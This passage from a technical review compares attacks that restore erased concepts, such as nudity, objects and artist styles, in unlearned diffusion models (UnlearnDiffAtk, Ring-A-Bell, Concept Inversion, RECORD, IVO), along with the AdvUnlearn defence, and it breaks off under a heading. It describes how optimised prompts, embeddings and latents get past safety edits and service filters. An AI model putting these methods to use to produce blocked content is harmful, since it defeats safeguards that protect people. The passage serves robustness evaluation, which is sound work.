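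The test uses the 200 I2P prompts with the highest nudity scores, with their original seeds and guidance scales. The detector, OpenNSFW2, scores each image for explicit content, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Unlearned model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6% | 60% | 54 |
| ESD | 46% | 61% | 15 |
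| MACE | 12% | 22% | 10 |
| SPM | 46% | 68% | 22 |
| Receler | 26% | 70% | 44 |

Without an attack, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 50% on the same prompts, a baseline that the 2023 tables lack. ESD and SPM, at 46%, barely reduced what the detector found, while UCE reduced it to 6%. Under attack, however, UCE's rate rose to 60%, about the same as ESD's 61%. The attack success rates alone don't show that UCE worked well on ordinary prompts while ESD did little even there.

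Four of the five models scored higher under attack than the unedited model did without one, which shows that the edits gave little protection against this attacker. It doesn't show that unlearning made the models worse, because optimised prompts would probably raise the unedited model's score too. Receler's result is the most surprising because its developers train it against adversarial prompts, yet the attack succeeded most often against it. MACE held up much better than the rest, with an increase of only ten points.

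The fall in UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD on nudity, from 76% in the 2023 figures to 61% in these, doesn't show that ESD has become harder to break. ESD's no-attack rate, which doesn't involve UnlearnDiffAtk, also changed, from 20% to 46%. The two evaluations used different prompts and different detectors. NudeNet looks for particular exposed body parts, while OpenNSFW2 judges the image as a whole. The two teams may also have used different versions of the ESD weights. Any of these differences could move the score by many points without any change in ESD itself.

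Zhang and colleagues used five tokens and 40 iterations on nudity, but Komaei Koma and colleagues don't state how many tokens or optimisation steps they used when running UnlearnDiffAtk. The 2026 figures can be compared with one another if all five models faced the same settings, but without the token and step counts, readers can't easily judge whether MACE's 22% reflects a better edit or a search that stopped too soon.

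## Ring-A-Bell: prompts made without access to the unlearned model

UnlearnDiffAtk needs the unlearned model's weights, and a tester has to repeat its search for every model. Ring-A-Bell, the method Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) present in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, needs only a text encoder. A tester can therefore prepare the prompts offline, without the unlearned model, and then run them on any number of models or online services.

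Hsu and colleagues reasoned that unlearning may only break the link between a concept and the words that usually name it. Other text might still produce an embedding that leads the denoiser to generate the concept, and Ring-A-Bell searches for such text.

### From paired prompts to a concept vector

The tester first writes $N$ pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair describe much the same scene, but only one of them, $p_i^{+}$, contains the target concept, while the other, $p_i^{-}$, leaves it out. With $T(p)$ for the embedding of prompt $p$, the concept vector is the average difference:

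$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[T(p_i^{+}) - T(p_i^{-})\right]$$

Averaging over many scenes cancels much of what is specific to each one, so $d$ should represent the concept itself. Hsu and colleagues used 50 pairs for nudity and 30 for violence.

The tester then takes a prompt $p$ from a test set and moves its embedding towards the concept:

$$e = T(p) + \lambda d$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the shift. The shifted embedding $e$ probably doesn't correspond to any real text, so the last step searches for the text that comes closest to it:

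$$\min_{\hat{p}\in S^K}\lVert T(\hat{p}) - e\rVert_2^2$$

Here $S$ is the encoder's vocabulary and $K$ is the number of tokens in the new prompt. Hsu and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm that starts with 200 random prompts and runs for 3,000 generations. In each generation, it favours the prompts with the closest embeddings, then combines and alters them to produce the next. The search runs the text encoder many times but never generates an image. The resulting prompt replaces the whole original, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the original and adds a few tokens.

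The unlearned model's weights, $\theta'$, don't appear in any of these formulas. Two unlearned models with the same text encoder therefore have the same best prompt under this objective, even if developers edited them differently. This makes the prompts reusable, but the search can't target the weaknesses of a particular edit.

The method depends on the choice of encoder. Hsu and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14, which is also the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Edits such as ESD and UCE leave this encoder unchanged. Komaei Koma and colleagues object in *Erased but Exploitable* that an attacker may not know which encoder a deployed model uses.

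### The results in 2023

Hsu and colleagues tested 95 I2P prompts for nudity and 250 for violence, generating one image per prompt and checking the images with NudeNet and Q16. In a second test, called the union setting, they made three versions of each prompt with different lengths or shift sizes and counted a success if any of the three worked.

| Model | Nudity: no attack | Nudity: Ring-A-Bell | Nudity: union | Violence: no attack | Violence: Ring-A-Bell | Violence: union |
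|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 52.63% | 93.68% | 97.89% | 60.4% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD | 12.63% | 35.79% | 55.79% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 86.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strongest setting) | 2.11% | 42.11% | 57.89% | 16.0% | 19.2% | 40.4% |
| Concept Ablation | 58.95% | 89.47% | 96.84% | 62.0% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.89% | 68.42% | 94.74% | 50.4% | 79.6% | 98.8% |

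ESD produced nudity for 12 of the 95 original prompts, 34 of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, and 53 when any of three versions could succeed. The unedited model's count also rose, from 50 on the original prompts to 89 on the Ring-A-Bell prompts. Ring-A-Bell prompts steer models toward nudity more strongly than the originals do, which may explain part of the increase for ESD. ESD had about a quarter as many failures as the unedited model on the original prompts and almost two fifths as many on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, so the edit still had a considerable, though smaller, effect under attack.

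The scores also depend on settings the tester chooses before running the model. Ring-A-Bell's success rate against ESD on nudity fell from 35.79% with 16-token prompts to 20% with 77-token prompts. Replacing the genetic algorithm with another method of prompt optimisation lowered the rate to 11.58%, slightly below the 12.63% for the unaltered prompts.

### MMA-Diffusion

*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, 2024) describes a related attack that uses both text and images. One part searches for prompts that get past a filter while keeping the meaning of the forbidden request, and the other alters an image to get past safety checks. *Erased but Exploitable* groups the text attack with Ring-A-Bell as a black-box method that has access to the text encoder of the model under test. The text attack could count as fixed if testers reuse a published list of prompts, or as adaptive if they repeat the search with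 each model's own encoder. Repeating the search adapts the prompts to that encoder, but not to an edit made in the denoiser.

### Why testers reuse these prompts

Fixed prompts save much computing. At UnlearnDiffAtk's 26 minutes per prompt, attacking five models with 200 prompts each would keep one graphics card busy for about 18 days. With Ring-A-Bell, the tester makes 200 prompts once and uses them on all five models, generating 1,000 images. Developers of new unlearning methods can add such a test to their evaluation with little extra computing, and they still do. For example, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell to test their own method's robustness in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), and reported a low attack success rate.

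A low attack success rate with these prompts is weak evidence of robustness, because it shows only that a list of prompts chosen without using the model under test mostly failed. An adaptive search can also fail, but it at least uses information about the model.

### Receler: 1.38% or 61%

*Erased but Exploitable* (2026) and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) show how little one can conclude from a single Ring-A-Bell score. The papers share their first two authors, and both run Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk on models edited to remove nudity. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* also covers ACE, which applies its edit to the denoiser's predictions both with and without the prompt, and EAP, which adds an adversarial procedure to protect other concepts.

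| Paper | Unlearned model | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erased but Exploitable* | UCE | 6% | 32% | 60% |
| | ESD | 46% | 55% | 61% |
| | MACE | 12% | 2% | 22% |
| | SPM | 46% | 60% | 68% |
| | Receler | 26% | 61% | 70% |
| *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* | ACE | 12.3% | 0.20% | 2.81% |
| | Receler | 17.3% | 1.38% | 19.14% |
| | ESD | 12.8% | 45.68% | 76.35% |
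| | EAP | 28.6% | 53.13% | 21.74% |

One paper reports that Receler resists Ring-A-Bell almost completely, while the other finds it more vulnerable than any other model it tests. The papers give enough detail to rule out some explanations for this difference, but not to identify the right one.

Counting images rather than prompts can't explain the gap. The 1.38% is a share of 4,000 images (200 prompts with 20 seeds each), or about 55 images. Even if each came from a different prompt, only 27.5% of the prompts would have succeeded at least once, less than half of 61%.

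The two papers may well have used different prompts. *Erased but Exploitable* turned its 200 I2P prompts into Ring-A-Bell prompts of 16 tokens. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* doesn't state the source or length of its attack prompts. Its ordinary prompts come from another benchmark, Six-CD, and the unedited model produced nudity for about 85% of them, compared with 50% in *Erased but Exploitable*. Prompt length alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 60 points, since it changed ESD's score by only 16 points in the 2023 experiments.

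The two papers may have used the same detector. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* used OpenNSFW2 on images from its ordinary prompts, with the same threshold as *Erased but Exploitable*, but doesn't name a detector for the attacks.

The other rows of the table suggest that the two Receler models differed. The prompts in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* succeeded 46% of the time against ESD, not far from the 55% in the other paper, so they did work. UnlearnDiffAtk, which doesn't use these prompts, also did much worse against Receler in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, succeeding 19% of the time instead of 70%. A Receler model trained for longer or with different settings would explain both low scores, but this is a guess, since a difference in the original prompts could also have affected both attacks.

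### When the attack does worse than the original prompt

In *Erased but Exploitable*, MACE produced nudity for 12% of the original I2P prompts (about 24 of 200) but only 2% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts (about four). Someone who saw only the attack score would conclude that MACE was almost perfectly robust, even though the original prompts succeeded six times as often.

In the original UnlearnDiffAtk benchmark, an attack couldn't succeed less often than the unchanged prompts, because Zhang and colleagues counted prompts that succeeded unchanged as successes of the attack. Ring-A-Bell discards the original text, including whatever made it work. ACE and Receler also scored lower under Ring-A-Bell than on ordinary prompts in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, although the two sets of prompts may have come from different sources.

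One possible reason is that Ring-A-Bell moves every embedding toward the concept, where an edit is likely to be most effective. An edit that blocks the obvious embeddings could still miss those of the less explicit I2P prompts. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Poor prompts could also produce a low score. Running the same prompts on the unedited model would help check this, but *Erased but Exploitable* gives no Ring-A-Bell score for unedited Stable Diffusion. The prompts succeeded about 60% of the time against Receler and SPM, so MACE's 2% can't be explained simply by prompts too weak to produce nudity in any model.

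### What fixed sets are still good for

A fixed prompt set tests every model on the same prompts, so no model gets a better score just because a search against it went badly. Fixed prompts work quite well for comparing the five models in *Erased but Exploitable*, where Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk produce the same ranking, from Receler as the most vulnerable to MACE as the least. But Ring-A-Bell underestimates the risk by very different amounts for different models. Its score is six points below UnlearnDiffAtk's for ESD and 28 points below for UCE.

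The same argument is weaker for comparisons between papers. Ring-A-Bell is a procedure for making prompts, so two teams that use different source prompts, concept pairs or lengths will get different lists. Their scores are comparable only if they use the same list, seeds and detector, and test the same weights. Receler's two scores show how large the discrepancy can be when readers can't confirm these details.

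A fixed set of prompts can also reveal failures that an adaptive attack misses. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against EAP 53% of the time, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 22% of the time despite having access to the weights. This is a good reason to run both attacks and treat the higher score as the better indication of the worst case.

The other argument for fixed sets is that they are realistic. Hsu and colleagues note that an ordinary user can change the prompt but not the model, and an outsider without the weights can't run UnlearnDiffAtk. But that person can still look at each image and reword the prompt. Hsu and colleagues had to do something similar when testing their prompts on online services in 2023. Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the video service Gen-2 blocked nearly all the nudity prompts in their original form, and the team needed an average of 33 to 45 token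 changes per prompt to get the images.

Ring-A-Bell prompts are also easy to recognise. In *Erased but Exploitable*, a gibberish detector flagged all of them, compared with 51% of the original I2P prompts. A service could block many of them this way, although a filter this strict would also reject a lot of ordinary text. Testing a model with unmodified Ring-A-Bell prompts is a reasonable way to estimate how it would respond to a user who copies prompts from a published list, but it reveals little about how the model would respond to one who keeps adjusting the wording until something works.

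## Concept Inversion: learned inputs that are not words

UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell both produce text that a person could type. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) instead introduces Concept Inversion, an attack that learns a vector to take the place of a word but matches nothing in the text encoder's vocabulary. The attacker needs the unlearned model's weights and some example pictures of the target concept, which an image search can supply. The attacker isn't allowed to change the weights, because fine-tuning the model on the example pictures would trivially bring the concept back. A successful attack would contradict the claim, made for ESD earlier that year, that access to the weights isn't enough to get around the edit.

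### The same loss, a larger search space

The text encoder starts by looking up a vector for each token in the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 this word vector has 768 numbers. The encoder then processes all the word vectors together and outputs the embedding that guides the denoiser. Concept Inversion adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and lets the attacker choose its vector $v$ freely. With $c(v)$ for the embedding of a prompt such as "a photo of" followed by the made-up word, the attacker solves

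$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, c(v), t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $x$ is one of the example pictures. At each step the attacker adds noise to an example, runs the unlearned model's denoiser on it, and adjusts $v$ to reduce the error. Pham and colleagues used 6 pictures for a style, 25 for a celebrity and 30 for an object. They ran 1,000 steps on one graphics card, or 5,000 for celebrities. The finished vector can go into many different prompts and works with different seeds.

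This is the loss that UnlearnDiffAtk minimises. UnlearnDiffAtk uses a single target picture and several added tokens, but the main difference is that it has to end on real tokens. Every real token has a word vector, so if $V$ is the set of those vectors and $L$ is the loss,

$$\min_{v\in\mathbb{R}^{768}} L(v) \;\le\; \min_{v\in V} L(v)$$

for the same pictures and the same number of word positions. Allowing any vector can lower the best achievable loss but never raise it.

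The effect can be large. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) measured it on an ESD model edited to remove Van Gogh's style, keeping P4D's loss and varying the search. P4D's own search over 64 real tokens restored the style in 6.6% of images. A better search over 64 real tokens restored it in 64.0%, and a search over embeddings restored it in 99.8%. Searching over embeddings with the denoising loss above, instead of P4D's loss, also gave 99.8%.

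### The results in 2023

Pham and colleagues tested every erasure method for Stable Diffusion that they knew of by September 2023, including two not yet described here. Selective Amnesia fine-tunes the model to produce substitute images when prompted for the concept, with penalties that protect its other abilities. Negative Prompt does not change the weights and instead steers each generation away from the concept's name. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the target concept, averaged over ten objects and two celebrities, with 500 images for each.

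| Model | Objects: ordinary name | Objects: learned vector | Celebrities: ordinary name | Celebrities: learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 77.9% | – | 90.9% | – |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Concept Ablation | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
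| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

For styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how closely images matched an artist's real work. The average rating rose from 1.31 when the prompt used the artist's name to 3.7 when it used the learned vector. For nudity, the average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the unedited model. But the unedited model received only the ordinary prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that the edited models were more prone to nudity.

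The results for Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion provide little evidence about forgetting, because neither method changes the model's weights and the concept is certainly still there. Standard textual inversion failed to break only these two methods. Pham and colleagues had to include the methods' steering in the loss so that the learned vector would counteract it.

Pham and colleagues concluded that an attacker could fully circumvent all seven methods, but some of their own figures don't support so strong a claim. Against Forget-Me-Not, the learned vectors produced no churches or English springers and produced chain saws in only 0.2% of images, though they produced parachutes in 93.4%. The team had tuned these Forget-Me-Not models themselves because the method's developers gave no training details. They add that the few models on which the attack was less effective could also produce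 poor images for unrelated prompts, so the failures may come from general damage to the models.

### Recall or re-teaching?

Concept Inversion applies textual inversion, a technique for teaching an image generator a new concept. For example, a user can supply a few photographs of their own dog and train a vector that makes the model draw that dog. No one assumes that the model had already learned what the dog looks like. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a later benchmark that uses both learned embeddings and inverted latents, describes textual inversion as a way for users to inject concepts from a few reference images.

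A learned vector that makes an unlearned model draw churches might work by recall or by re-teaching. In recall, the weights still contain what a church looks like, and the vector retrieves it in a way the edit didn't block. In re-teaching, the vector itself contains a description of a church, and the model assembles one from towers, arched windows and stone walls. Freezing the weights doesn't rule out re-teaching, since the new information can be in the vector.

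Pham and colleagues favour recall, partly because vectors learned on the edited models also made the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw the concept. They infer that the edits only moved the concept to other inputs. But the original model can also draw towers and windows, so a vector that described a church by those parts would transfer too. The team also found that the learned concepts could be placed in new scenes about as well as in the original model. The inventors of textual inversion used the same check on concepts that were new to the model, so passing it is not evidence of recall.

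### A model that never saw the concept

The most direct control is to run the same attack, with the same pictures and budget, on a model trained without the concept. Suppose learned vectors produce churches in 60% of images from the unlearned model. If the attack produces them in only 5% of images from a model trained without churches, re-teaching can explain little of the 60%. If it produces them in 55%, the attack provides almost no evidence about what the edit left behind.

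Pham and colleagues tried two small versions of this control. They trained one diffusion model on all ten handwritten digits and another on every digit except zero. Textual inversion produced worse zeros from the second model. They also compared four film characters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in the training data, whereas a search found few images of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. Textual inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099.

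Both experiments support recall, but the evidence is example pictures without success rates, and worse results are not the same as failure. It is also unclear how far the experiments apply to the concepts in the benchmarks. A model is unlikely to produce Spider-Man 2099's specific costume by chance, but a model trained without nude pictures could still generate skin, faces and bodies in swimwear, and might need little help to combine them.

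A full-scale version would be expensive. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an imperfect substitute because it could still produce nudity after its developers filtered the training data. Testers could save money by using concepts newer than a model's training data, if they can find ones as generic as a church or a painting style.

### Limits on the input

A tester can also limit how much information the attacker's input can hold. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so each token holds at most 15.6 bits. The other rows of the table count each number at 16-bit precision.

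| What the attacker chooses | Most it can hold |
|---|---|
| 5 real tokens | 78 bits |
| 64 real tokens | about 1,000 bits |
| 1 word vector (768 numbers) | about 12,000 bits |
| A whole prompt embedding (77 × 768 numbers) | about 950,000 bits |
| An initial latent (4 × 64 × 64 numbers) | about 260,000 bits |

These are upper limits, and most of the bits in a vector probably make no visible difference, but the gaps are still large enough to matter. Five tokens can't describe a church in any detail, so if they restore one, most of the church must come from the model or the original prompt. A whole embedding can hold a detailed description. Testers could narrow the gap by keeping the learned vector close to those of real words, using fewer example pictures, or stopping the search early, then check whether the concept still returns.

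### Comparing unlearning methods

If re-teaching explained every success, the results should depend on how well a model generates images in general and hardly at all on how developers edited it. Figures from Beerens and colleagues allow a rough check. They learned 500 embeddings for each model with the denoising loss and generated one image from each. SalUn fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for the concept, and ScissorHands works on the weights most sensitive to the unwanted data.

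| Object | Unedited model, ordinary prompt | ESD | SPM | SalUn | ScissorHands | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 98.8% | 95.6% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 22.8% | 96.6% |
| Garbage truck | 93.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.6% | 18.0% | 96.2% |
| Parachute | 84.0% | 91.2% | 73.6% | 63.0% | 4.8% | 46.6% |

ScissorHands stands out for its low scores, but Beerens and colleagues note that it damages image quality far more than the other methods. The low scores could mean that it removed the objects or that it draws most things badly. The search may also have been too weak, since using P4D's loss raised its church figure from 22.8% to 64.6%.

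AdvUnlearn provides an unplanned check on the attack itself. It edits only the text encoder, which an attacker bypasses by supplying the embedding directly. The denoiser is unchanged, so the original encoder's embedding for "parachute" still produces parachutes. Yet the search found a working embedding less than half the time. SalUn's 63.0% and SPM's 73.6% on parachutes therefore can't count as evidence of partial removal, since the attack did even worse against an unedited denoiser.

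Comparisons between methods also need to measure how well each model retains other concepts, particularly now that some developers train against learned vectors. STEREO learns such vectors during training and uses them to determine what to suppress. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted a STEREO model edited against nudity for pictures of a person and got degraded, barely recognisable figures. If learned vectors fail to produce nudity in such a model, it may be because the model can hardly generate people.

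### RECORD and the random starting points

RECORD, the method Beerens and colleagues propose, is the better search over real tokens in the Van Gogh comparison above. It starts with a prompt of 64 random tokens and makes 20 passes through the positions in random order. At each position, it uses gradients to pick 64 promising replacements from the vocabulary, computes the loss for each, and keeps the best one only if it also lowers the loss on a fixed reference set.

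RECORD reached 75.2% on churches and 70.6% on nudity against ESD, and 33.0% on Van Gogh's style against AdvUnlearn. Its lead over UnlearnDiffAtk is hard to judge because Beerens and colleagues had UnlearnDiffAtk fill 64 positions instead of adding a few tokens to the original prompt. Only the first few positions started from the target prompt. Run this way against ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk produced churches in 4.8% of images, while an ordinary prompt produced them in 20.2%.

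Their more unusual finding is that wherever they started the search on the ESD model, they found a nearby embedding that restored Van Gogh's style. They tried many starting points, some close to the target prompt (the prompt followed by random characters) and some far from it (random characters alone). They say that the other unlearned models behaved the same way, and conclude that the edits suppress concepts without erasing them from the weights.

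The finding suggests that the denoiser can produce the style easily. A small change to an almost arbitrary embedding is enough to get a recognisable Van Gogh, which would be unlikely if the edit had destroyed the features that such a painting needs. Searches that began close to the target prompt also moved away from it, and did so more in the unlearned model than in the unedited one. This fits avoidance, in which the edit mainly blocks the area around the concept's name.

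However, a search that succeeds from every starting point is a weak test of forgetting. A tiny change to almost any photograph can make an image classifier name almost any object, and working embeddings near every starting point may likewise be a general property of large continuous inputs. Beerens and colleagues also ran the search on the unedited model and found working embeddings near its starting points, but this only shows that the search works on a model that knows Van Gogh. They didn't try a style that the model had never seen. If embeddings for that style also turned up near every starting point, the finding would not show whether the edited model remembers Van Gogh.

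Beerens and colleagues' measurements inside the denoiser also leave the question open. They compared activity in its middle layers when the unedited model generated a Van Gogh-style image and when unlearned models did so from RECORD prompts. The activity differed as much as it would for unrelated prompts. They take this to mean that unlearning changes how the denoiser responds to text but removes nothing. It could equally mean that the unlearned model builds the image in a new way, which is closer to re-teaching.

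### Working backwards from the picture to the noise

The attacker can also leave the prompt unchanged and choose the initial latent noise. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) start with a picture of the erased concept and run generation backwards through the unlearned model, a procedure called inversion, to find an initial latent that leads to that picture. They then run the model forwards from that latent and compare the result with the original. Across nine unlearning methods and six concepts, the models reproduced the pictures well, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels or more.

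Reproducing a picture proves little if the latent is so odd that no random draw would resemble it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore also compute how likely each latent is under the normal distribution from which the sampler draws its noise. With $m = 16{,}384$ numbers in the latent, the negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log P(z_T) = \frac{m}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z_T\rVert_2^2$$

For real random noise, this comes to about 23,250, give or take 90. They measure how far the latents of pictures of the erased concept are from the values for real noise, and divide by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 means the two kinds of picture are equally far from noise, and a high ratio would indicate successful erasure. The highest ratio was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes, and many unlearned models scored about the same as the unedited one.

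The likelihood formula depends only on the latent's length. The compressed version of a church photograph, scaled to the typical length of 128, would have the same likelihood as real noise, even though it would still encode a church. A high likelihood also doesn't mean the sampler is likely to draw that latent, because the chance of landing near any particular point in 16,384 dimensions is practically zero. So these results don't estimate how often a user with ordinary random seeds would see the concept.

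An initial latent also has as many numbers as the compressed picture it leads to, so it has enough room to encode the picture itself. Rusanovsky and colleagues consider whether inversion is therefore too powerful to test forgetting. They cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them, and inverted the result through a model edited to remove churches. Once the squares were back in order, the picture's similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, though a classifier no longer recognised a church. They point out that the shuffled picture came out worse (15 decibels) and that its latent was less likely, scoring 23,890 against 23,050 for the intact picture, where higher means less likely. This shows that the method can distinguish a natural picture from a scrambled one, but not that it can distinguish a concept the model once learned from one it never saw.

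Part of the disagreement is about the word "memory". Rusanovsky and colleagues count anything the model can generate as memory, including what it generates by generalising beyond its training data. Their conclusion follows from that definition, but under it a model trained without any images of churches could also "remember" churches.

*TINA* (2026) describes an inversion attack that uses no text and consistently restores erased concepts. Its successor, *TINA+* (2026), warns that standard inversion is not enough to show that knowledge survived if even a random diffusion model can yield a path that seems related to the concept.

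### IVO: optimising the initial latent

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack called Initial latent Variable Optimization (IVO). IVO inverts a reference picture of the concept into a latent through the original model, then adjusts that latent five times. One part of the loss pulls the unlearned model's prediction towards the original model's prediction for the same prompt, and the other keeps the image close in meaning to the starting latent. The unlearned model then generates an image from the adjusted latent with the ordinary target prompt, such as one asking for a parachute.

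Averaged over six concepts, IVO succeeded on 94.17% of prompts against ESD, 86.46% against UCE, 59.58% against STEREO and 57.50% against AdvUnlearn. For each prompt, Li and colleagues inverted five reference pictures and generated six images from each, and they counted the prompt as a success if any of the 30 images succeeded. Their detection criteria were also lenient. A painting counted as a Van Gogh if the classifier ranked him among its top ten artists, and bare feet or a bare belly counted as nudity.

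On the ESD models, the attack's success depended more on starting from a latent made from a picture of the concept than on the part of the loss meant to reactivate the concept. Removing that part of the loss lowered the score from 95.42% to 90.42%, while starting from random noise instead of the inverted picture lowered it to 60.83%.

Even the 60.83% may depend heavily on repeated tries. With ordinary prompts and one image per prompt, the ESD models produced the concept in 14% of images on average. If five random starts were independent and all prompts for a concept were equally likely to produce it, about 45% of prompts would do so at least once without optimisation. Li and colleagues don't report that baseline.

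They checked whether IVO just copies its reference pictures. Few of the attacked models' images were near-copies, and they resembled the references less often than images the unedited model made from the same kind of latent. The reference seems to supply a layout and some visual features, and the model fills in the rest. As with learned vectors, it is unclear how much of the parachute comes from the model.

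### What a success proves in each input space

A successful prompt of a few real tokens remains the strongest evidence that an unlearned model retains the concept. It also matters most in practice, since anyone can type it. A 64-token RECORD prompt is just as usable, but the search that produced it had more tokens to choose and used the original model as a guide, so the prompt itself could supply part of the concept.

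A learned word vector or embedding proves that someone with the weights can recover the concept without retraining. Whether the explanation is recall or re-teaching, this is a security failure for a developer who publishes the weights, but not for a service that accepts only typed text. A single word vector is better evidence about forgetting than a whole embedding, and the small experiments by Pham and colleagues give some reason to think that recall plays a part. Determining how large a part would require success rates from a model that never saw the concept.

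An inverted or optimised latent shows that the unlearned denoiser can still produce a picture of the concept from some starting point. IVO shows that this can happen even when the prompt names the concept, so whether the edit suppresses the concept depends on the starting noise as well as the prompt. Neither result shows that the weights supplied the concept, because the attacker began with a picture of it.

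If an attacker can choose a whole embedding or latent and still can't produce a church, that is better evidence that the concept was removed than a failed search over five tokens. This holds only if the model still draws other buildings well and the same search succeeds on an unedited denoiser.

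## AdvUnlearn: unlearning trained against adversarial prompts

The attacks described so far start after the developer has finished editing the model. A developer can also run an attack during the edit and train the model on whatever it finds. Researchers have long used this technique, called adversarial training, to make image classifiers resist manipulated photographs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied it to ESD and called the method AdvUnlearn. They tested whether the training had worked using UnlearnDiffAtk, which most of the team had also worked on.

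### An attack inside the training loop

AdvUnlearn puts one optimisation problem inside another. With $\theta'$ for the weights of the edited model and $\hat{c}$ for an adversarial prompt, the developer solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\; \ell_u(\theta',\hat{c}) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat{c} = \arg\min_{c'}\; \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta',c')$$

and $c'$ has to stay close to the prompt that names the concept. The inner problem is an attack. Its loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is the one P4D uses, so it looks for a prompt under which the edited model predicts the same noise as the original model does for the concept. The outer problem is the edit. Its loss $\ell_u$ applies ESD's training target to the prompt that the attack has just found, rather than only to the word "nudity".

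Each change to the weights can block one adversarial prompt but leave others working or make new ones work, so the two steps alternate for 1,000 rounds. In each round, the attack places a random vector in front of the concept prompt and adjusts it for 30 gradient steps, then the developer updates the weights once. As in Concept Inversion, the vector doesn't have to match a real token.

The inner attack takes most of the computing time. One round takes 78.57 seconds on an RTX A6000 graphics card, so the whole edit takes about 22 hours. A version with a single attack step takes 12.13 seconds per round, but UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeds on 28.87% of the nudity prompts instead of 21.13%.

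How the adversarial vector is combined with the concept prompt during training also matters. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 36.63% of the time when Zhang and colleagues replaced the prompt with the vector, and 45.07% when they added the vector to the prompt's own word vectors. Training with the vector as a prefix worked better, but part of that advantage may arise because UnlearnDiffAtk also puts its tokens in front of the prompt.

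### The term that protects retention

Adding the attack to ESD and changing nothing else lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 73.24% to 43.48% but reduced image quality. FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48, compared with 16.70 for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4.

To compute FID, testers run real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network that turns each picture into a vector. They then compare the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) vectors:

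$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A model can have a good FID even if its pictures don't match their prompts, so Zhang and colleagues also report the CLIP score, the average similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each picture and its prompt. They computed both measures on 10,000 images generated from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The unedited model has a CLIP score of 0.311.

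To limit the damage, they added a second term to the outer loss:

$$\ell_u(\theta',\hat{c}) = \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta',\hat{c}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,\tilde{c},t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\tilde{c},t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The prompts $\tilde{c}$ come from a list of 243 short descriptions of ordinary objects. The term penalises any difference between the edited model's predictions for these prompts and those of the original model, whose weights are $\theta^*$. A language model first removed prompts that might lead to the target concept. Without this filter, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity was 38.03% instead of 21.13%, presumably because some of the prompts trained the model to retain nudity.

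The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between robustness and retention. As it rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the CLIP score improved from 0.282 to 0.300, while the attack success rate rose from about 13% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for unlearning nudity.

### Why AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder

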